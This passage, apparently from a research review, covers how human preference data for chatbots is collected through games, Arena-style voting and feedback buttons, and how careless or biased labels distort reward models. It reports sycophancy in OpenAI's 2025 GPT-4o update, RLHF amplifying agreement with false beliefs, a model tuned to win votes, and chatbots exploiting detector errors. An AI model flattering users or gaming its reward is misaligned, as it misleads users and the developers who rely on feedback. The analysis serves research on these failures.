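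*Tracing Tomorrow*, a game for British teenagers, had a better reception. It takes 15 to 20 minutes and presents dilemmas about technology that predicts mental health problems from people's online activity, such as whether to tell your parents about a warning. Lyreskog, Pavarini and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Design Bioethics Methods*, randomly assigned teenagers to the game or to a survey with equivalent questions and answer options in the same order.

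Players felt much more present in the story than the survey group did, and they enjoyed it more. They also lost track of time more easily and reported more insight into the ethical issues, but they were no more curious or motivated to learn more. Both groups were about equally likely to say that their answers reflected their real values and what they would do in life.

That last result is encouraging, because players might have acted out a character instead of answering for themselves. The designers tried to prevent this by asking people to play as themselves and giving them no avatar. But the teenagers were judging their own sincerity, and Lyreskog and colleagues didn't compare the two groups' choices. A game could push everyone towards telling their parents and still leave them feeling they had answered honestly.

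The groups also became less comparable during the study. Of the 554 people who began it, 103 remained in the game group and 198 in the survey group. Many players didn't return to the original browser tab after the game, which automatically excluded them. Those who returned may have been more patient or liked the game more, and either would inflate the game's scores.

In the public release of *Tracing Tomorrow*, almost all players clicked every optional button with facts about mental health and the technology, which suggests that people can play a game and still read carefully. The Moral Machine also offered more information at a click, but its designers kept text to a minimum to reach a huge audience. *Tracing Tomorrow* reached 7,337 people in its target group, far fewer than the Moral Machine reached but more than enough for most surveys.

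### From a public game to an AI system's values

Some of the Moral Machine's designers helped develop a system that makes ethical decisions by combining people's preferences. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes the system, which learned those preferences from about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using the data this way, because the Moral Machine was designed to describe what people prefer, and using its data to test whether an algorithm acts morally treats those preferences as a moral standard.

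Awad and colleagues, who designed the site, later wrote that the responses are not enough on their own for programming cars, because the site restricted what people could answer. They would leave the rules to policy experts, who could use public opinion to break ties or prepare for objections.

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) compares language models' choices on the same test with people's. It warns that dilemmas with two options may exaggerate some preferences, since many people choose a neutral option when they have one. Training a chatbot to match the human answers more closely could therefore teach it to make distinctions that most people reject.

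A public exercise about chatbots could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a website asks whether a chatbot should argue for higher or lower taxes, and 60% of visitors choose higher. The developer learns which way visitors lean, but most of them may have wanted the chatbot to explain both sides. One more button would add that option. Some visitors would press it to avoid thinking, so the developer could show two options to a random half of visitors and three to the rest, and ask some of those who chose the middle option why. The developer should also try more than one wording, because Bigman and Gray's results changed a lot when they made their wording blunter.

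To measure how the game itself affects people's choices, the organisers could recruit a representative sample and randomly assign each person either the game or a plain page with the same questions. Any difference in their choices would come from the presentation. Comparing the game players in this sample with ordinary visitors would show how much the results depend on who chooses to play. Feedback on inconsistent answers could come in an optional second round, since making it compulsory in the Swiss survey seems to have driven away more than a tenth of the people who started.

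## Public votes and feedback buttons

Public voting sites for chatbots offer free use of AI models that often cost money elsewhere, a more practical attraction than the Moral Machine's dilemmas and results page. In return, the sites ask visitors which of two answers they prefer. Arena, the best known of these sites, had more than 10 million users a month by June 2026 and had collected over 82 million votes.

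### Two anonymous answers

An Arena visitor types any question, and two unnamed chatbots answer it side by side. She can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. If she can't decide, she can keep chatting with both. The site shows her the models' names only after she votes. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to everyone's votes, giving a score to each model instead of each answer, and ranks the models by score.

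The French government opened a similar site, compar:IA, in October 2024 to collect preferences from French speakers. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report that the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors don't need an account and can start as soon as they tick a box allowing reuse of their data. They can also react to single messages. After giving feedback, they see the models' names and an estimate of the energy the answers used.

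In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they designed the interface to "reduce friction" for people contributing data. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get so many strangers to grade by the same standard. Most of the choices that make voting easy also have drawbacks.

| Choice | What it brings in | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors write their own questions | Varied, realistic questions from people who know what they wanted | Gold questions, and several people's opinions of the same two answers |
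| No scoring rubric | Quick votes | A shared idea of what "better" means |
| No training or entry test | Anyone can start at once | Any assurance that voters can spot a false claim |
| No pay | Low costs, and nobody clicking for money | The power to ask for more care |
| No account (compar:IA) | Casual visitors and school classes | Age, occupation and voting history |

The sites also can't choose who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, on average fewer than three each, so Arena had little evidence of how careful most of them were.

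Termignon and colleagues think compar:IA's visitors are also unusually interested in AI. Because the site may publish any prompt, people tend to keep confidential work off it, and some ask short questions to test the models rather than questions they need answered. The team has no information about who the voters are, so it can't reweight the votes to represent the French public.

The compar:IA site offers no pay, rankings or badges, and Termignon and colleagues see this as a sign that people take part spontaneously. That is less convincing for schools, where a student who has to compare two chatbots for a class may mainly want to finish the exercise. Pix, a French online platform for learning digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026.

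### Any vote reveals the names

Both sites hide the models' names until after the vote, because someone who knew that one answer came from a famous company might vote for the company. They have to reveal the names eventually because many visitors come to find out which model is better.

Revealing the models' names only after a vote also makes the names a reward for voting. Visitors get that reward whether they have read both answers or neither. Some try to learn the names before voting. In July 2025, Arena strengthened a filter that removes conversations in which people try to get a model to identify itself, for example by asking its name. The filter flagged just under 4% of votes.

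Nobody appears to have measured how often people vote just to see the models' names. On compar:IA, visitors have cast fewer than half as many votes as they have written prompts. A conversation can contain several prompts, so this ratio doesn't show what share of visitors vote, but it suggests that many leave without seeing the names. Arena could test the effect by giving a random group of visitors a button that reveals the names without a vote. If that group voted less often but its votes agreed more with those of careful judges, curiosity was probably leading to some careless votes.

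The closest evidence involves a different kind of reward, which is getting back to an interrupted chat. Many people use Arena to chat with a single model they have chosen, without voting. Arena began to interrupt some of these chats with a comparison, and people who voted then returned to their chat (Arena, 2026).

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company interrupted 10% of these sessions from March 2026 and found that the resulting votes favoured the answer on the left. People could skip, and Arena doesn't count skips, so this bias comes from people who chose to vote. Votes also favoured models from the same company as the model the person had been using.

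Arena calls these biases new, which suggests that it hadn't seen them in ordinary battles. A likely explanation is that people read the left answer first, found it good enough and clicked. But people in these chats also asked longer and harder questions than usual, and Arena hasn't published the size of the bias or tested its cause. Arena now adjusts the ranking for both biases, which should be enough to rank models fairly but can't show which clicks on the left reflected real preferences.

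### How many votes are careless?

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of poor vote. Apathetic voters have no reason to judge carefully, so they click more or less at random. Adversarial voters want a particular model to win, and in simulations a determined group could raise its model much further in the rankings than random clicks would. Arbitrary votes come from people who try to judge well when neither answer is clearly better.

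Zhao and colleagues tested how much apathetic voting would change Arena's rankings. They treated 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models as people's true preferences, replaced some with random votes, recalculated the ranking and followed three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. With 1%, only the Mistral model moved of the three, by two places.

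Random voting pulls every model's win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between models but should mostly preserve their order. It helped one model and hurt another in this dataset because the average model took part in only about 1,700 battles. With so few battles, luck already affected the order of closely matched models, and the random votes reshuffled them. Arena has far more votes now, so the same share of random votes would probably move a model fewer places.

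Random clicking is also the least harmful kind of voter apathy. If the same 10% of voters always chose the longer answer instead, models that write longer answers would rank higher.

The 10% is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues write that nobody has studied how the average visitor to such a site behaves, so they can't estimate the real share of apathetic votes. Counting disagreements between voters doesn't help, because careful people disagree too.

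They showed this with four computer science students who were keen on the subject and had unlimited time. The students judged chatbot answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, on qualities like organisation and reasoning. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, 17 of the 20 agreement scores were below 12 and the highest was 27. Four students is a tiny group, but a lack of effort can't explain their disagreement.

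Zhao and colleagues don't think a site should throw such votes away. If careful people split evenly between two models, the models are probably about equally good at that kind of question, which is worth knowing. They suggest asking voters for a short reason, which might make apathetic people think or discourage them from voting. Asking for a reason would also bring back some of the friction that Arena's designers removed.

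Arena's designers had already published some evidence that its votes were better than this criticism might suggest. Chiang and colleagues took samples of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Two graduate students, whom they call experts, judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

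| GPT-4-Turbo against | Its win rate with voters | Its win rate with the two experts | Agreement between voters and each expert | Agreement between the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |

Voters and experts both put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead, and getting the order right matters most in a ranking. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between the two groups to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

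The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because two people who both usually pick the stronger model will often agree by chance. If voters and experts had chosen independently in each battle, picking GPT-4-Turbo at the rates in the table, they would still have agreed 67% to 75% of the time (ignoring ties). The votes were therefore much better evidence of which model was stronger than of which answer was better in a given battle. A reward model learns from individual battles, so this weakness matters more for training than for ranking.

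The table can't show how many voters were careless either. Voters favoured GPT-4-Turbo less strongly than the experts did, which could have happened if roughly a fifth to a quarter of the votes were random and the rest matched the experts. It could also have happened if everyone read both answers but some missed an error that took a search engine to find. Today's models make fewer obvious mistakes than Llama-2-13b did, so judging their answers is probably harder for voters in 2026.

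In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from people whose voting patterns suggest they aren't responding to the quality of the answers. The filter should catch someone who votes at random hundreds of times, but it is unlikely to catch a visitor who does so twice and leaves.

### Corrections for length, tone and false claims

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate what the models wrote from how they presented it. They added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes:

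P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + g × d)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the models' scores, d is the difference in length between their answers, and g is the effect of length, which Li and colleagues estimated from the votes. They measured d relative to the two answers' combined length, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between short answers than between long ones. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, g is large, and a model gets less credit for winning with a long answer.

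The full version also counted headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

This doesn't prove that voters were using length as a shortcut. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that works through its reasoning may be both longer and better, in which case the correction removes deserved credit. They hoped to investigate this with randomised trials. The effects of style on votes also vary with the task, which is why Arena went back to the uncorrected formula in August 2025 as the default for its ranking of chatbots that search the web.

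Arena extended the method to emoji and tone in 2025. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. When the formula accounted for tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

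The Llama result came from a version that Meta had tuned to appeal to people. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena added the publicly released version to the site and tightened its rules.

People worry most that a well-presented answer will win despite being wrong, and correcting for style addresses this only indirectly. In July 2026, Arena began checking the claims in answers. It samples battles, extracts statements that an AI system can check on the web, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. By launch, it had checked over two million claims and found that about 87% of those in ordinary chats were true.

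Models that did well with voters were only slightly more accurate than others, and most of the top models fell in the ranking as Arena gave accuracy more weight. Visitors can now choose a ranking in which accuracy counts for 25% and votes for 75%. Arena doesn't rely on accuracy alone, because a chatbot could avoid false claims by refusing to say anything informative.

The style and accuracy corrections change the models' scores but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the original votes can still learn to favour long, cheerful answers. This is a practical concern because LMArena, since renamed Arena, shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers, according to its page *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress*. Arena also trains reward models itself. According to its *Product Changelog*, it launched a service in July 2026 that ranks models using reward models based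 on millions of votes.

Arena has also started to rely less on asking people to vote. Since June 2026, it has ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, partly by what users do, such as whether they download the finished file or have to ask again. Users who want the file will download it anyway, so Arena doesn't have to persuade them to vote. But a download shows only that someone wanted the file, which could still be full of mistakes.

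### Feedback inside a product

People using a chatbot at work or at home usually have a task to finish, and judging answers isn't part of it. Clicking a thumbs-up button takes little effort, but it records a reaction to a single answer, with no comparison. A side-by-side prompt gives the company a comparison, but users must read two answers when they wanted one. They are in much the same position as the Arena visitors whose chats turned into battles, and may be just as tempted to choose whichever answer they read first. Cai and Li add that a company can't check users' consistency by asking them to judge the same answers again, as it could with paid annotators.

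Without asking users for feedback, companies can also measure how often they return, how long they stay and how much they write. These measures cover everyone, including the great majority who never press a feedback button. But the measures don't show why a user returns, which could be because the chatbot gives good advice or because it always takes her side.

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of user feedback contributing to a bad result. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

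OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. In this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also concluded that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

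This explanation is more cautious than the popular one, in which thumbs-up clicks taught ChatGPT to flatter. The update also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI thought any of them might have played a part. Its account doesn't describe a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

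Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, whose thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it chose to rely on the users' approval.

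The weakness in this process is that thumbs ratings helped both to train the model and to test it. If people tend to approve of being agreed with, training on their ratings makes a chatbot more agreeable, and a test that uses the same ratings then records an improvement. A useful check would have needed different evidence, such as whether the chatbot still corrected people who were wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to offer some versions to volunteers for feedback first.

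In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this change helps depends largely on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it counts return visits, a flattering chatbot could score well for months.

### Careless clicks and sincere ones

The votes that worry Zhao and colleagues and the ratings that misled OpenAI pose different problems, but they can produce identical data. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she sleeps four hours a night and feels fine. Answer A congratulates her on being one of the few people who need little sleep. Answer B warns her that such people are rare and suggests sleeping longer for a week. The label is "A over B" whether a user clicks A because it is on the left or reads both answers carefully and clicks A because it is what she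 hoped to hear.

The first user's click is careless. If the answers had been swapped, she would have clicked B, and she might well fail a gold question. She could improve if the site gave her more time or a better reason to read.

The second user is paying attention and chooses sincerely. She would choose A again if the sides were swapped, and she would notice if one answer were nonsense, so by the usual standards she is an excellent annotator. Her choice is reliable evidence of what pleased her at that moment. It becomes misleading only when a developer treats it as evidence of which answer was more accurate or better for her.

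Engaging design can make either problem worse. One-click voting and rewards for any vote mostly encourage carelessness. Choosing feedback signals because they predict return visits, as Han and colleagues did with the heart button, is more likely to reward whatever pleases people in the moment. Removing careless voters won't solve the second problem, and could make the preference for flattering answers look stronger because fewer random clicks would dilute it.

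It can be hard to tell whether voters choose long answers because they have read them and like the detail, or because they want to avoid reading them. To investigate, a site could show a random half of its voters which claims in each answer are false before they vote. If the voters who saw this information cared much less about length, the other voters had probably been using length as a substitute for checking. If they still preferred long answers when both were accurate, the preference would look more genuine.

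A sincere liking for warmth or neat formatting isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Termignon and colleagues note that many known biases in preference data reflect ordinary human tendencies rather than annotator errors. A user is the best judge of whether a tone suits her, but she is less able to judge whether a medical claim is true or what she will think of the advice in a month.

To evaluate advice, a company could ask a random sample of users some time later how it had turned out. Many wouldn't reply, and those who did might not be typical. But the woman who sleeps four hours a night would at least have had time to find out whether answer A was right about how well rested she was.

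## What careless labels do to a reward model

The harm from a careless click depends on how the person chooses an answer without judging it. Random clicks mostly make a reward model's predictions of what people prefer less confident, but clicks that follow a shortcut can train the model to score the wrong answer higher.

### Mixing careful and careless choices

Suppose many people compare the same two answers, A and B. Each person judges carefully with probability c, and careful people choose A with probability p. The rest of the time, people follow a shortcut that picks A with probability q. The share of labels favouring A is then:

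Observed share = cp + (1 − c)q

The developer sees only this share, and the reward model learns the score gap that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to it. *How Humans Help LLMs* uses the same model of annotators but fixes q at 0.5, so careless annotators choose at random.

Suppose 80% of careful people prefer answer A to answer B on how long to boil an egg, because B gets the time wrong. If people judge carefully 70% of the time and otherwise click at random, the share of labels favoring A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. A reward model trained only on careful labels would score A 1.39 points higher than B. One trained on the mixed labels would still score A higher, but by only 0.90 points.

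Suppose answer A is long and full of headings, answer B is shorter and clearer, and raters choose A in only 35% of careful judgments. They judge carefully 60% of the time and otherwise choose the longer answer 90% of the time. The observed share choosing A is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.57. A reward model trained on these choices scores A slightly higher, even though most of the judgments were careful and raters chose B in those by almost two to one.

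With these preferences, A wins whenever c is below about 0.73. More generally, if careful people prefer B and the shortcut favours A, the labels point the wrong way when:

c < (q − 0.5) / (q − p)

Close preferences are the easiest to reverse. If 45% of people choose A when they judge carefully, people have to judge carefully about 89% of the time for B to win. If only 10% choose A when they judge carefully, just over half the time is enough.

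One very active person can cause a reversal even when everyone else is careful. Suppose ten careful people each label 20 pairs like the last one, while someone competing for a place on a leaderboard labels 300 and picks the longer answer nine times out of ten. She supplies 60% of the 500 labels, so c is 0.4 and the observed share rises to 0.68. In Zhou's image-labelling game, a few players supplied nearly half of the labels.

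| Example | c | p | q | Observed share for A | A's lead with careful labels only | A's lead with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| Choosing the longer answer | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.57 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| One leaderboard player | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.68 | −0.62 | 0.75 |

A limit on labels per person would prevent the last reversal, but only if it were below 75. A limit would be useful even if the player were careful, because without one her taste would count 15 times as much as anyone else's. With contributions this uneven, the eleven people are a less reliable sample of what people in general prefer than three people who contribute equally.

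### What more labels can fix

Random clicks narrow the gap between the answers, so the developer needs more labels to see which one is ahead. In the egg example, it takes about 2.6 times as many to reach the same confidence. With enough labels, the right answer will still be ahead, even if its lead stays too small.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with half of its labels random scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models can recognise the better answer. When all of the labels were random, the score was 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Scores fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety. Real annotators probably also click at random more often when a question is hard, which would widen this gap.

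Collecting more labels doesn't correct for a shortcut. In the second example, if the developer collects 100 labels, B has less than a one-in-ten chance of winning a majority by luck. With 1,000 labels, it has practically no chance.

The effect of careless labels depends on whether raters' errors are independent. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that passing changes in a rater's state of mind average out if they are independent and centred on the rater's normal judgement, but not if working conditions push many raters the same way for a long time. They focus on stress and distressing content, and offer a hypothesis without data. The same reasoning applies to interfaces, since a countdown timer hurries everyone who uses it.

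Running the site for longer won't reduce the leaderboard player's share of the labels if she keeps playing at the same rate. Recruiting other people would, but it would take more than 40 careful people, instead of ten, to outweigh her 300 labels.

### How training exploits a shortcut

A reward model learns what winning answers have in common from many different pairs, rarely from hundreds of comparisons of the same two answers. If longer answers win too often, length itself raises the score.

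Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process using a standard idealised description of the final training step:

New probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a chatbot can give only the two answers from the second example, and gives the long one 30% of the time before training. With β at 5, the result depends heavily on the kind of carelessness:

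| Labels | Long answer's lead | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | −0.62 | 2% |
| 30% random clicks | −0.43 | 5% |
| 40% shortcut | 0.28 | 64% |

If the developer doubles β, random clicks make even less difference, because long answers almost disappear with or without them. With the shortcut, the share of long answers rises to 88%.

Shapira and colleagues studied a different shortcut, agreeing with a user who is wrong. Their analysis assumes unlimited labels, so a small sample can't explain the bias. They show that a modest amount of training makes a chatbot agree with false beliefs more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Annotators' biased choices can create this gap.

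The reward gap between an agreeing answer and a correction depends on how strongly people prefer each one, as well as how often it wins. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine of ten pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where its mistake is blatant. The average gap then slightly favours the correction, even though the agreeing answer narrowly wins nine pairs. Careful labelling may therefore be especially valuable for pairs that contain a blatant mistake.

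Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a chatbot write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more candidate answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

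This is good evidence that training follows the direction of the reward gap. It doesn't show that careless labels caused the gap, because the reward models came from existing projects and Shapira and colleagues didn't test the people who had labelled the data. They suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who asks a question also judges the answers, because she may believe the misconception in her question. If they are right, this would be a problem for Arena and for feedback buttons, where people normally judge answers to their own questions.

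### Confident answers and missed mistakes

Older evidence suggests that people's errors lean in one direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make chatbots write more cautiously or more assertively. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

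| Tone | Answers crowd workers marked as wrong | Answers the researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers look the most accurate in the crowd workers' figures and the least accurate in the researchers' figures. The table excludes refusals. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

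The workers don't seem to have been clicking at random. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues planted answers to the wrong question, and workers rated these below the alternative more than 97% of the time. But spotting an irrelevant answer is much quicker than checking facts. The researchers told workers to use Wikipedia or Google, but paid them 60 pence to check two answers for seven kinds of error. Since the median worker earned over £13 an hour, a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. Someone working that quickly might well trust an answer that sounds confident.

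Other workers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This doesn't show that an assertive tone caused the higher ratings, because good answers may also sound more confident. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did, so a confident wrong answer could easily be rated higher than a refusal.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They call this preliminary, since the models differed in other ways. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they checked the 300 examples. The chatbots are from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but better chatbots wouldn't make hurried people check facts more carefully.

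### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of bad labels in two newer datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same reply from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. These cases include the "Hello" exchange, which one person had rated all over the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted all 44 by hand:

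| Likely explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A correct answer about burying a geocache, rated 89 and 15 |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

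The categories are educated guesses, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, because a person with no preference and one with a very unstable preference can give identical ratings. The sorting also took into account whether a reply gave people anything to have a preference about, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar exchanges landed in the first category. Some of the differences may be reasonable, since the same reply can be good in one conversation and poor in another.

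Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they can't show how common inconsistency is. The paper's wider figures don't settle this either. In the main results, 20% of closely similar pairs in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the figure is 55%.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. In 16.7% of comparisons, a person's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. This percentage may not apply to other requests, because there were only three pairs and one researcher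 decided what counted as equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that the errors lean one way, which neither of these results shows. They calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in randomly chosen sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio close to 1 suggests that the person had no steady view of the theme. The less consistent half of raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65.

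If inconsistent raters really are more lenient, treating everyone's ratings equally could teach a chatbot to tolerate more harm, and collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people wouldn't fix that. But the measure of consistency compares ratings of different requests within a theme, not repeated ratings of the same request. A person who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones could therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all 95.

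A rater who answers at random could also look lenient. Her clicks on a scale from 0 to 100 will average about 50, so if careful raters average 65 on the same requests, she will seem 15 points more lenient. Comparing the two groups on plainly harmless requests would help distinguish random clicking from real leniency, because a random clicker would look too strict there.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of requests, removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. To imitate a small labelling project, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Some close verdicts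 would probably change with any random half of the raters, so a comparison with random halves would show how much inconsistency matters. The changed verdicts also aren't necessarily more accurate.

Inattention could explain many of the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions persist among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases, but they give no figures. They found that traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid the problem by choosing raters by such traits. They didn't train reward models with and without the inconsistent raters' labels, so it remains unknown whether removing those labels would produce a better chatbot.

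### What noise-robust training can repair

Noise-robust training tries to learn the right preferences from labels that contain errors. If a developer knew c and q, she could simply run the mixture formula backwards:

p = (observed share − (1 − c)q) / c

In the example with the longer answer, this gives (0.57 − 0.36) / 0.6 = 0.35, the share of careful people who prefer A. But c and q can't be worked out from the labels. The share of labels favoring A would also be 0.57 if everyone had judged carefully and 57% had preferred A.

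Many methods get around this by assuming that errors are random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a standard test in which researchers swap the winner and loser in a fixed share of pairs, chosen at random. Swapping 15% of pairs has the same effect as random clicking on 30%, because half of random clicks match a careful person's choice. A method that passes this test can handle the egg example, but may still fail when people choose the longer answer.

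Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that some methods do handle random errors well. They use a penalty with a special property: the penalty for a label and the penalty for the opposite label always add up to the same constant. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, then:

Average penalty with errors = (1 − 2e) × average penalty without errors + a constant

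As long as e, the share of labels that are wrong, is below half, the reward model that does best on the faulty labels also does best on the correct ones. The usual penalty doesn't guarantee this. It keeps growing as the reward model becomes more confident that a label is wrong, so a few bad labels can have a large influence.

The proof assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on what the answers say, but it does when raters take shortcuts. Suppose raters make 40% of their choices with a shortcut that picks the longer answer nine times out of ten, and the other 60% are always right. The labels are then wrong 4% of the time when the longer answer is better and 36% of the time when the shorter one is better.

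*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the label error rate vary from answer to answer. Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate these rates, so the method sets aside 5% of the original training data as trusted labels. A second model estimates each answer's error rate by making the corrected labels resemble the trusted ones for similar answers. The reward model then trains with a penalty that allows for those errors.

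On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the resulting reward model explained 80% of the variation in the correct labels, compared with 65% for ordinary training and 77% for the best competing method. A chatbot trained with the new reward model also scored higher on the HarmBench safety test, at 0.794 compared with 0.665 after ordinary training. Trusted labels don't guarantee an improvement like this, since the best competing method that used them did hardly any better than the best one that didn't.

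Pan and colleagues created the errors artificially, so the results don't show how well the method handles the mistakes of real people in a hurry. They also used ratings of single answers and left comparisons between two answers to future work. Most importantly, the trusted labels must be free of the shortcut. Pan and colleagues suggest getting them from experts or from repeated labelling of the same answers. Repetition would reduce random errors, but if everyone prefers confident answers, the trusted labels will favour them too.

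Noise-robust training could also treat honest disagreement as error. In one example, Pan and colleagues compare a reply that offers practical help with one that offers sympathy. They assume the practical reply is truly better and count choices of the sympathetic one as noise, though some people may sincerely prefer sympathy.

Estimates of how much noise a dataset contains may have the same problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences from Anthropic. About 78% of the choices would have to be random clicks to produce that many wrong labels. That is hard to believe, so many of the "noisy" labels probably come from people who read both answers and disagreed with the majority.

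If a developer knows which shortcut people use, she can correct for it directly, as Arena does for length. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. The penalty leaves the rest of the reward model alone, but it requires reliably detecting when an answer agrees with a false belief. They warn that it is hard to tell a neutral answer from a soft endorsement, and that a chatbot may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

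## Attention checks, response times and answer patterns

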